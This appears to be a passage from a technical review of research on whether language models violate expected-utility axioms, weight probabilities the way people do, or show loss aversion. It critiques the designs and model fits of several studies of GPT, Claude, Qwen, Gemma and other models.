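Economists call a curve of this shape an inverse S. B loses a lot of weight because it is not certain, while D loses little by offering 20% instead of 25%. A general distaste for risky prizes would not be enough to explain the usual pair of answers. The curve w(p) = p^1.51 could explain a valuation of 7 tokens for a 50% chance of 20, but it makes both ends of the range equal 0.714, so the usual pair is again impossible.

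Probability weighting is one possible explanation for answering A and D. Another is that the decision maker also cares about what the rejected option would have paid. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that such a decision maker can give these answers and still obey independence, once the description of an outcome includes the comparison with the rejected option.

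Allais's other problem, the common-consequence problem, uses larger sums. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives the usual dollar version. The first choice is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Taking the sure million in the first choice implies 0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million), and taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second implies the reverse.

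Rank-dependent utility can also allow this pair if the step from 99% to certainty carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the weights are 0.088 and 0.009. With that curve, however, the pair occurs only if $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. Their median exponent of 0.88 makes it worth 4.1 times as much, so their median parameters predict the gamble both times. They also warned against trusting the curve so close to certainty.

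### Three early models, three results

The first results for language models are now of historical interest. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that Binz and Schulz found a humanlike preference for certainty in GPT-3. In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reported that text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, violated independence in the opposite direction to people, becoming more cautious where people become more willing to gamble. In the common-ratio problem, that would mean choosing B and then C.

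An inverse-S curve cannot produce B and C, because those choices would require the inequality above to be reversed. If text-davinci-003 weighted probabilities at all, its weighting curve had a different shape from the human one.

*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reports that GPT-4 passed both problems but failed Ellsberg's. The pass could have several explanations. A model that maximises expected value would choose B and D, which is consistent with independence, and so would a model that recalls the answers the axiom requires.

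### The axiom tests in *Sparks of Rationality*

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. They used open-weight models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 (released in 2024) and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The largest model had 70 billion parameters. Qwen3 can answer with or without written reasoning, so they compared the two modes in the same model. For Olmo 3, they compared a reasoning version with a conversational one.

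| Axiom | What the models had to do | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders | Declining to compare them, or changing the choice with the order |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one and staying silent at the same cost | A cycle, in which each option beats one of the others |
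| Continuity | Choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | Switching more than once |
| Independence | Choose between two lotteries, then between mixtures of each with the same third lottery | A reversed preference |

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axiom more often than those that didn't. Asking a model to act out an emotion, or adding an emotional signal to its internal activations, lowered compliance modestly, and stronger interventions lowered it more. Tak and colleagues concluded that conversational models often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that there is no sound basis for using them in economic settings.

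The four scores differ in how easy they are to earn by chance. A chooser who picks between A and B at random avoids a cycle in three out of four triples, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. That chooser passes a completeness or independence item half the time, but would almost never switch exactly once across 21 continuity questions. An average over the axioms therefore depends on how many items of each kind it contains.

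Rank-dependent choosers can satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, so only the independence test could distinguish them from expected-utility choosers. The example that Tak and colleagues print doesn't distinguish them. The model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so every theory in which more money is better predicts that the model will choose it, whether or not the theory includes a weighting function.

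Tak and colleagues also told the model in the prompt to maximise its monetary gain, because the test needs lotteries with a known ranking. But this instruction replaces any preference the model has with the experimenter's. A model that fails such an item has therefore made a mistake, and passing shows only that it followed the instruction and recognised the better lottery, which is not evidence against rank dependence.

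In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) summarises the study as finding widespread violations of the axioms, with substantially better compliance when models use more reasoning. This is a fair account of the scores, but it does not establish that language models reverse their preferences as people do in Allais's problems, or that more reasoning prevents such reversals. Tak and colleagues' separate estimates of weighting curves bear more directly on that question.

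### How often people violate independence

The textbook account makes the human pattern look nearly universal. If the same people answered both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, at least 45% of them must have given the forbidden pair. Experiments with real money find much lower rates. Mullainathan and Rambachan collected these figures from other researchers' work:

| Pattern | Share of participants or of their choices |
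|---|---|
| Allais's common-consequence pattern, pooled across experiments with real money | 16% |
| The same pattern in the median experiment | 13.7% |
| Common-ratio pattern (A and D) | 15.6% |
| Reversed common-ratio pattern (B and C) | 12.9% |
| Certainty effect, a special case of the common-ratio pattern | 8.3% |

A model that obeyed independence in both problems would behave like most paid participants. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". They found it was more likely to appear when the payoffs were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top prize, and when participants saw a plain list of probabilities.

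Language models usually aren't paid for their choices, and most prompts state the probabilities outright. It is therefore fairer to compare them with people who answered hypothetical questions, who tend to violate the axiom more often than people who are paid based on their choices.

### Violations that come from random error

The reversed pattern in the table is almost as common as the famous one, which suggests that many violations are random errors. Suppose everyone obeys expected utility but picks the wrong option 17% of the time, independently in each choice. Someone who prefers either A and C or B and D would then answer A and D about 14% of the time (0.83 × 0.17), and B and C equally often. These rates are close to the observed 15.6% and 12.9%.

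Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated the error rates needed to explain people's violations of expected utility in new problems that their algorithm had constructed to elicit such violations. For gambles with two payoffs, the median rate ranged from 4.5% to 13.7%, depending on the type of problem. A few problems required a rate of nearly 20%.

Random error can make one violation much more common than the other, so an imbalance between them does not rule out error. In the random-utility models described earlier, mistakes are more frequent when two options are close in utility, and dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. A chooser who prefers A to B by 1.39 units picks A 80% of the time under the softmax rule at temperature 1. The preference for C over D is then only 0.35 units, so the chooser picks C 59% of the time. The chooser therefore picks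 A and D in 33% of trials and B and C in 12%, although the underlying utilities obey independence exactly.

The imbalance between the two violations reverses for a chooser who prefers B, as an expected-value maximiser does. If that chooser picks B 80% of the time, it picks B and C in 33% of trials and A and D in 12%. A noisy expected-value maximiser would thus tend to show a violation in the opposite direction to people's in the common-ratio problem, like that of text-davinci-003. In the common-consequence problem, the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices, so this kind of noise makes the two violations equally frequent.

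Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend the strong paired choice test, which counts a violation only when the majority choice changes. In the example, noise pulls the share choosing C towards one half but cannot push it below. Kahneman and Tversky's result still counts as a violation, because 80% chose A and only 35% chose C. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to 143 earlier designs, 41% showed the common-ratio effect and 7% its reverse. Under the weaker test, which counts any fall in the share choosing the safer option, 79% had shown the effect.

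Because of the same issue, economists disagree about whether people have such preferences at all. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked 900 participants for amounts instead of choices. Participants stated what certain sum would be as good as B, and what sum, received with a 25% chance, would be as good as D. Expected utility requires the two sums to be equal, and the answers showed no systematic difference between them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that average valuations are a poor test of the theory, because they can take almost any values if noise is added to expected utility.

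Valuations may be an even poorer remedy for language models. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared choices and prices in four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the likelier, smaller prize but put a higher price on the unlikely, larger one. A test based on prices could therefore produce a different result from one based on choices.

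An experimenter can easily run the strong test on a model by repeating each question in both orders or by reading the logits, as Buchanan and Foster did. Noise can be ruled out for text-davinci-003 only if it chose the gamble in more than half of its answers to the first question and the safer option in more than half of its answers to the second, which a reversed violation alone doesn't establish. GPT-4's pass is harder to attribute to noise because random errors tend to break consistency, but recall could explain it.

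Tak and colleagues removed one source of noise by running the models at the equivalent of temperature zero. But for a reasoning model, this gives only the answer reached by one line of reasoning, which may not be typical. In one sample they print, Qwen3 8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered $30. Repeating the questions would measure how often such errors occur, but a choice between a better and a worse lottery would still not test probability weighting.

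A sound test also needs well-chosen amounts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 (10.5%) produced the common-ratio effect, and in all 383 the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. A large set of random gambles could therefore miss a real weighting curve, while a model may recall the answers to gambles that use the textbook amounts. To avoid both problems, a test could offer 2,850 for sure against a 75% chance of 4,000, and then a 20% chance of 2,850 against a 15% chance of 4,000. Tversky and Kahneman's curve with linear utility predicts the sure amount in the first choice and the 15% chance in the second, a combination that violates expected utility.

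## How models weigh probabilities

Since 2024, researchers have looked for probability weighting more directly by fitting weighting curves to the answers of more than a dozen models. Some of the curves bend the way people's do, some bend the opposite way, and some are straight. Nearly all the experiments used two-outcome gambles, which can show that a model distorts probabilities but can hardly show that its weights depend on rank. The one test with three-outcome gambles used a small model from 2024, whose choices resembled neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory. There is therefore no good evidence that any language model is a rank-dependent decision maker.

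### Reading the curves

On an inverse-S curve, such as Tversky and Kahneman's with γ below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Many studies use a different formula, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed:

w(p) = exp(−κ(−ln p)^θ)

Here θ sets the shape of the curve and κ its height (papers often write them as α and β). The curve is an inverse S when θ is below 1 and an S when θ is above 1 (*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, 2026). With κ = 1, it crosses the diagonal at a probability of about 0.37. When both parameters equal 1, w(p) = p.

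An S-shaped curve underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones, which is the opposite of what the human curve does. Suppose an agent with linear utility faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100. It would pay up to $169 for full insurance if θ = 0.69, but only up to $69 if θ = 1.18.

A certainty equivalent reflects utility as well as probability weighting, so *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) uses the utility function to convert each certainty equivalent into an implied weight, then fits the curve to those weights. Errors in the utility function can still distort the fitted curve.

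### The first estimates, from 2024

The earliest studies are out of date, since all their models are from before 2025. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models 56 gambling games. Each game listed seven sure amounts beside a gamble, and the model had to accept or reject each amount. They ran every game 100 times and kept only models that switched between accepting and rejecting once, in a consistent direction, in more than 80% of their answers. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met this criterion.

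For gains, both models had straight weighting curves. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo had an inverse-S curve that was more strongly curved than people's. Ross and colleagues concluded that both models judged the chances of gains more rationally than people do, and that GPT-4 Turbo judged the chances of losses less rationally.

Both results have another possible explanation. The sample prompt includes the gamble's expected value, so a straight curve may only show that the model used that figure. The bent curve for losses may come from mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable with losses and sometimes acted against its own stated strategy. Suppose a model values a gamble correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks a random point between the two outcomes. On average, it will value a 10% chance as if it were 18% and a 90% chance as if it were 82%. These averages produce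 what looks like an inverse-S curve, even though the model never distorts a probability.

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used two price lists of 14 rows each to separate utility from probability weighting. On the first list, option A pays 20 with a 30% chance and 5 otherwise. Option B offers a 10% chance of a prize that rises from 34 in the first row to 850 in the last, and pays 2 otherwise. On the second list, A pays 20 with a 90% chance and 15 otherwise, while B offers a 70% chance of a prize that rises from 27 to 65, and pays 2 otherwise. The model had to name the last row in which it would still choose A.

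The following table shows why two lists are useful. It gives the prize above which different choosers would take B.

| Chooser | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 77 | 27 |
| Linear utility, inverse-S curve (θ = 0.69) | 48 | 30 |
| Linear utility, S-shaped curve (θ = 1.18) | 109 | 26 |
| Square-root utility, no distortion | 267 | 32 |

Curved utility makes a chooser switch to B later on both lists. An inverse-S probability weighting curve makes the chooser switch earlier on the first list, where B offers a long shot, and later on the second. We can therefore learn about both utility and probability weighting from the two switching points together.

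Jia and colleagues repeated the lists 300 times with each of three models. They fitted Prelec's curve with κ fixed at 1 and compared the results with estimates from a human sample. The last three columns of the table below show what the average estimates imply.

| Chooser | Average θ | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 50% chance | Weight of a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 0.69 | 0.169 | 0.460 | 0.809 |
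| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 0.835 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 0.125 | 0.484 | 0.870 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 0.069 | 0.523 | 0.932 |

Claude and Gemini had milder versions of the human curve, while GPT-4 Turbo had the opposite one. For gains, the two studies disagree even about GPT-4 Turbo. Ross and colleagues found no distortion, while Jia and colleagues found an S-shaped curve.

The direction also varied within a model. Estimates from single runs ranged from 0.45 to 1.32 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.39 to 1.27 for Gemini. When the prompt described a person with a randomly chosen age, sex, education, marital status and home area, GPT-4 Turbo's average fell to 0.85 and Gemini's rose to 1.22, reversing both curves. Claude's average stayed below 1, at 0.64.

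These reversals seem to come almost entirely from the first list. On the second list, the average estimates for GPT-4 Turbo imply that it switches when the prize is about 31, with or without a persona. On the first list, they imply that it switches at about 91 with a persona and at about 1,000 without one, which is beyond the last row. Gemini shows the same pattern in reverse. A change in how readily a model takes one kind of long shot was therefore enough to reverse the curve.

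The answer format added to the problem because the model had to name a row from 1 to 13, so it could not report preferring B in every row or in none. A chooser with linear utility and θ = 1.18 would take B in every row of the second list, but would have to give the same answer as one that switched after the first row. The published figures may also contain an error. For Claude 3 Opus, the reported standard deviation of θ is 0.26, but the estimates range from 0.555 to 0.81, and numbers in that range cannot have a standard deviation above 0.13.

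### Later estimates

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reused the design with 56 games on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, another model from 2024. The estimated γ for gains was 1.001, which makes the weighting curve almost straight. For losses, γ was 0.800, which produces an inverse-S curve that gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.144 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.837. This distortion was milder than that of Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose γ for losses was 0.69.

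This matches the earlier finding that distortion appears for losses and not for gains, but the estimate for losses is fragile. It fell to 0.700 when the prompt gave the player a man's or a woman's name. The two names also produced the same values for all three loss parameters (0.800, 0.600 and 0.700). Such round, identical values may mean that the fitting routine stopped at a preset limit or starting value. The formula also fitted answers about losses much less well than answers about gains, so random error could again explain some of the curve.

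#### A betting task with the opposite result

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, adapted the Cambridge Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study risk-taking. The player sees ten boxes, split between red and blue in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1, and one of them hides a coin. They guess the colour of that box and stake 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the guess. Five models and 120 people played 64 rounds each. Two of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models released in 2025.

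Li and colleagues described the choice of colour with the formula

Pr(red) = c·r^a / (c·r^a + (1 − c)(1 − r)^a)

where r is the share of red boxes, c is a bias towards red and a is the distortion. A value of a above 1 gives an S-shaped curve. The averages for the models ran from 4.33 to 4.99, compared with 2.93 for people. Li and colleagues concluded that all five models exaggerate high probabilities and shrink low ones more than people do.

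That conclusion depends on treating a = 1 as undistorted. With a = 1 and no colour bias, a player facing six red boxes and four blue ones guesses red 60% of the time. Guessing red every time wins more often, so a player who knows the odds perfectly and wants to win should always guess red, which would require an infinite a. The models chose the majority colour almost every time, and the fitting procedure capped a at 5, so their estimates ended up close to that limit. People sometimes guessed the minority colour, which lowered their estimate. A high a could therefore reflect either distorted probabilities or reliable choices. The human estimate of 2.93 is another reason for caution, since it implies a strongly S-shaped curve, the reverse of what lottery experiments usually find.

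The bets could in principle separate the two explanations, because the formula also uses Pr, the probability of the chosen colour, to value each bet. With S points in hand, a bet of a fraction b is worth

Pr·ln(1 + S(1 + b)) + (1 − Pr)·ln(1 + ρS(1 − b))

where ρ measures risk aversion. However large ρ is, the best bet is never much below 2Pr − 1 for a player with plenty of points. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.98 makes Pr about 0.88 when the split is 6:4, so its best bet is at least 77% of its points, and more at the other splits. In fact GPT-4o generally bet less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually less than 30%. An undistorted but very cautious player would bet about 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. The low bets of GPT-4o and Gemini are thus hard to reconcile with the idea that they exaggerate high probabilities.

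The two reasoning models bet about 90% at every split. This is consistent with exaggerated probabilities, but also with maximising expected value, because a larger bet at favourable odds has a higher expected value. Li and colleagues describe the optimal strategy as always choosing the majority colour and betting 95%.

#### Nearly straight curves in a reasoning model

The axiom study by Tak and colleagues also included gambles for estimating a weighting curve. The model chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with one prize. The size of the prize made the gamble's expected value 5% to 15% higher or lower than the sure amount. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, its fitted Prelec curve was close to the diagonal, meaning that the model used the stated probabilities almost without distortion.

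Some of this result is secure even if the utility function is not. Suppose utility is x^ρ, where ρ now measures how curved utility is, and a sure amount s is as good as a chance p of winning G. Then s^ρ = w(p)G^ρ, and with Prelec's curve this becomes

s/G = exp(−(κ/ρ)(−ln p)^θ)

The certainty equivalents identify θ and the ratio of κ to ρ, but not κ and ρ separately. A curve on the diagonal therefore shows that θ is about 1, so the weighting curve is neither S-shaped nor inverse-S-shaped. However, a pessimistic weighting curve could still be offsetting a convex utility function.

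However, the experiment covered only the part of the curve between 30% and 70%. A chooser with the human θ of 0.69 would treat a 70% chance as 61%, which this design could detect, but would treat a 30% chance as 32%, which is hardly a distortion. The experiment did not include the rare events that lead people to buy lottery tickets and insurance.

The same method produced curves in other conditions, so it does not always produce a straight line like the one in the neutral condition. When Tak and colleagues added a fear signal to the model's internal activations, the model gave too little weight to small and moderate chances. Models that answered without reasoning are harder to interpret, because their choices often hardly changed with the gamble's expected value, and a curve fitted to such choices describes very little.

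| Study | Models | Task | Formula | Estimates | Evidence of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 56 games with price lists | Tversky–Kahneman | Gains: straight for both. Losses: inverse S for GPT-4 Turbo, more bent than people's | R² of 0.99 and 0.92 |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Two price lists for gains, 300 runs | Prelec, κ = 1 | θ = 1.18, 0.76, 0.88 | None |
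| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 56 games with sure alternatives | Tversky–Kahneman | γ = 1.001 for gains, 0.800 for losses | R² of about 0.87 for gains and 0.61 for losses, in the versions with named players |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Guessing a colour and betting on it | Ratio of powers | a = 4.98, 4.99, 4.76, 4.33, 4.81 (people: 2.93) | Check that the estimation had converged |
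| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3 4B with reasoning | One-prize gambles against sure amounts | Prelec, θ and κ free | Close to a straight line | Plotted curve compared with the diagonal |

### How well the curves fit

None of the five studies compared its weighting curve with expected utility using a measure that penalises extra parameters. Ross et al. and Corazzini et al. reported R², the share of the variation in the answers that a formula accounts for. Adding a parameter to a fitted formula never lowers its R², so a high R² does not show that the weighting curve was needed.

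In experiments like these, even the wrong theory would have a high R², because most of the variation comes from the size of the stakes. Suppose a chooser has linear utility and distorts probabilities as much as people do, with γ = 0.61 for both gains and losses. It values gambles on seven amounts from $20 to $200, won or lost with chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. Expected value has no parameters to fit and ignores the distortion, but it would still have an R² of 0.92 on these valuations. Ross and colleagues obtained the same R² for GPT-4 Turbo with five fitted parameters.

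Jia and colleagues estimated two parameters from two switching points by finding the range of values consistent with both and taking the midpoint. Almost any pair of answers yields an estimate this way, so they could not have tested how well the formula fits. They recommend that future work compare several models of choice. Li and colleagues report checking that the estimation algorithm had settled on stable values, which it can do even when the formula describes the behaviour badly.

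A better measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts a penalty for each parameter. With 5,600 choices, an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 4.3. Another paper, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), describes its prospect-theory fits by the curvature of the value function and by loss aversion, rather than by the weighting curve. Loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.585 across models.

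### Why two outcomes are not enough

A chooser distorts probabilities if it gives a stated 10% chance a weight other than 10%. It is rank-dependent if that weight also depends on the total probability of better outcomes. The most distinctive prediction of rank-dependent theory concerns outcomes ranked between the best and the worst, so gambles with only two outcomes cannot test it.

Other theories make the same predictions about such gambles. The economist Faruk Gul proposed in 1991 that people give extra weight to outcomes that would disappoint them, meaning those worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. With two outcomes, his theory gives the better one the weight

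p / (1 + b(1 − p))

where b measures the dislike of disappointment. Now take a common weighting curve, δp / (δp + 1 − p), in which δ below 1 means pessimism. The two formulas are identical when δ = 1/(1 + b). *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) notes this equivalence for two of the simpler versions of cumulative prospect theory. A researcher who fits one of them to two-outcome gambles cannot tell whether the chooser weights by rank or dislikes disappointment.

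Several studies of language models did not fit a rank-dependent formula. Corazzini and colleagues multiplied each outcome's value by the weight of its own probability and added the results, which is the separate weighting that rank dependence was meant to replace. Weights calculated this way need not add up to 1. With γ = 0.61 and linear utility, an even chance of $100 or $99 would be worth about $84, less than either prize. Jia and colleagues used a formula that agrees with rank-dependent utility for gains. It adds the value of the smaller prize to w(p) times the extra value of the larger one. Neither study tested one formula against the other.

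More recent work has mostly used gambles with two outcomes. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) both define their utilities for such gambles. The first also examines probabilities expressed in words, and the second compares reasoning and conversational models. Both estimate a probability-weighting parameter, γ. A γ different from 1 would be evidence that a model distorts probabilities, but it would not settle whether rank matters.

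### A test with three outcomes

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Google's 2024 conversational model Gemma 2 9B gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. Economists draw such gambles as points in a triangle. At each corner, one of the three payoffs is certain, and points nearer that corner give that payoff a higher probability.

The theories predict different patterns in the triangle. Let the utility of $0 be 0, that of $100 be 1 and that of $50 be u. Under expected utility, a gamble is worth

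p₁₀₀ + u·p₅₀

so the model should always accept the same exchange rate between a chance of $50 and a chance of $100. Lines joining equally good gambles are then straight and parallel. Under rank-dependent utility, the gamble is worth

w(p₁₀₀) + u·(w(p₁₀₀ + p₅₀) − w(p₁₀₀))

and the exchange rate changes across the triangle wherever the weighting curve bends. For the human curve, the lines are curved and fan out.

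To map Gemma's preferences, Zhu and colleagues had it choose between two gambles, kept the one it picked, and replaced the other with one drawn at random from the whole triangle. They repeated this 3,000 times, shuffling the order of the options and never showing the model its earlier choices. The kept gambles form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current state. If the model follows the softmax rule, it picks gamble z over z′ with probability π(z)/(π(z) + π(z′)), where π(z), the strength of z, is the exponential of its utility. The chain then spends time at each gamble in proportion to its strength, so a density map of the kept gambles shows which ones the model prefers, without assuming a utility function or a weighting curve.

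The resulting map did not resemble either theory's predictions. Zhu and colleagues suggested that theories of human choice may not transfer to language models, and that researchers may need new theories. They also used the map to steer the model's choices.

The evidence against expected utility is stronger than the evidence against rank dependence. Expected utility predicts straight, parallel lines whatever value u takes, so no utility function could fit Gemma's map if the map is accurate. For cumulative prospect theory, Zhu and colleagues drew a single picture with preset parameters (a value exponent of 0.88 and γ = 0.52) and compared it with Gemma's map by eye, rather than fitting the theory to Gemma's choices. The map of a rank-dependent chooser with an S-shaped weighting curve, like the one estimated for GPT-4 Turbo, would also have differed from that picture.

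The map is also uncertain. The chain rarely stays long at unattractive gambles, so parts of the triangle have few data points, and smoothing can make straight lines look curved. Gemma also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked it for the most it would pay to play each gamble, the resulting map was much coarser.

Fitting both formulas to the 3,000 choices, with a penalty for the extra parameters, would show whether any weighting curve improves on expected utility. Bernheim and Sprenger's three-payoff experiment would be more informative because it tests rank dependence directly.

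## Losses, gains and the reference point

Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory, and writers often use the term for other patterns. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines it as avoiding risk over gains and seeking risk over losses, which is a separate pattern that psychologists call reflection. Framing differs from both because only the description of the outcome changes.

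| Claim | One-line test |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion: a loss counts for more than an equal gain (λ above 1) | Does the chooser refuse an even chance of winning £12 or losing £10? |
| Reflection: people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses | Does the chooser prefer a sure £5 to an even chance of £10, but an even chance of losing £10 to a sure loss of £5? |
| Framing: people treat the same outcome differently when it appears as a gain or as a loss | Does the choice change when "200 of 600 people are saved" becomes "400 of 600 people die"? |

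Loss aversion and reflection can occur separately, as two choosers without probability weighting illustrate. The first, with λ = 2 and a linear value function, refuses the £12 bet because 12 is less than 2 × 10. This chooser shows no reflection, because when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options and so cannot affect the choice. The second, with λ = 1 and square-root values, accepts the £12 bet and shows reflection.

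For the same reason, loss aversion alone cannot explain why people gamble more when the outcomes are described as deaths, since both options are then losses. Researchers also cannot estimate λ from such questions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* notes that loss-only gambles reveal only the product of λ and the parameter for how decisively a model chooses.

### Loss aversion in nine models

A few coin-toss bets are enough for a rough estimate of λ. Under the method in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a chooser who would risk $4 for an even chance of winning $6, but would not risk $5, has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, with a midpoint of 1.35.

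The usual benchmark for people's loss aversion coefficient is about 2. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist (2024) cites two narrower reviews that found lower values. One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and estimated 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of brand choice and estimated 1.49 and 1.73.

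In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg tested nine models in June 2026. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, with every choice in a separate prompt. A third of the choices were between a guaranteed £0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The rest involved only gains or only losses. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12.

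The next table shows λ estimated from the bets that mixed gains and losses. The third column gives the prize, calculated from the fitted value functions, that would make the model accept an even chance of losing £10. The last three columns cover all 90 choices.

| Model | λ | Prize needed | Gamble taken when its expected value was higher | When lower | When equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 | 83% | 54% | 57% |
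| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 | 73% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 | 32% | 23% | 11% |

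The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study accepted a gamble only if the prize was about twice the possible loss. For most of the models, the prize had to be only 1% to 12% larger than the loss, and GPT-4o mini would have accepted a prize less than half the size of the loss.

The highest estimate, 1.59, means little because it comes from Llama 4 Maverick, which turned down most gambles whether they were good or bad. Every formula based on money predicted its choices worse than assuming a constant rate of gambling. Without this model, the estimates range from 0.88 to 1.19.

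### Why prospect theory still fits best

Marks and Vollberg used the BIC to compare how well several formulas fit each model's choices. Some version of prospect theory fit best for eight of the nine models. The better fit must come from something other than probability weighting or loss aversion, since every gamble had even odds and the loss-aversion parameter λ was close to 1.

One reason is the way models break ties. In a second task, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. In three sets of 1,350 answers, the models bought whenever the possible gain was larger than the possible loss and never when it was smaller. They also never bought in the 184 cases where the two were equal.

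When buying and refusing have equal expected value, the expected-value formula predicts a 50% chance of buying, so each refusal lowers its log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.693. The 184 ties of this kind account for nearly all of the formula's total shortfall, 127.5 out of 127.7.

Setting λ slightly above 1 fixes the problem, because it makes every tied bet slightly unattractive. The fitted value of 1.106 cut the BIC from 262.7 to 43.6 (lower is better). With a straight value function, any λ between 1 and 1.11 would produce the same choices, because the closest favourable bets had a gain-to-loss ratio of 10 to 9. The rule "maximise expected value, and do nothing if it's a tie" would also produce them, and it involves no dislike of losses. Marks and Vollberg are right not to interpret λ when choices are this regular.

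The other reason is curvature. Their "expected utility" formula curves the value of gains and losses symmetrically around zero, so it is prospect theory with λ fixed at 1. For Kimi K2.5 in the first task, adding this curve to expected value lowered the BIC from 2,055 to 1,352, and then adding λ lowered it only to 1,292. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the curve lowered the BIC by 363 points and λ by a further 11.

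A curve with an exponent below 1 implies reflection, so these models may share that part of the human pattern. But such a curve also shrinks the differences between large amounts, and it may fit better only because it predicts where a model makes mistakes. Adding λ improved the fit most for GPT-4o mini, by 661 points, and that model gave losses less weight than gains.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. On their own, these ratings would suggest the opposite of loss aversion, because eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses at every amount. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. The imbalance disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5 when each rated all the outcomes in one prompt.

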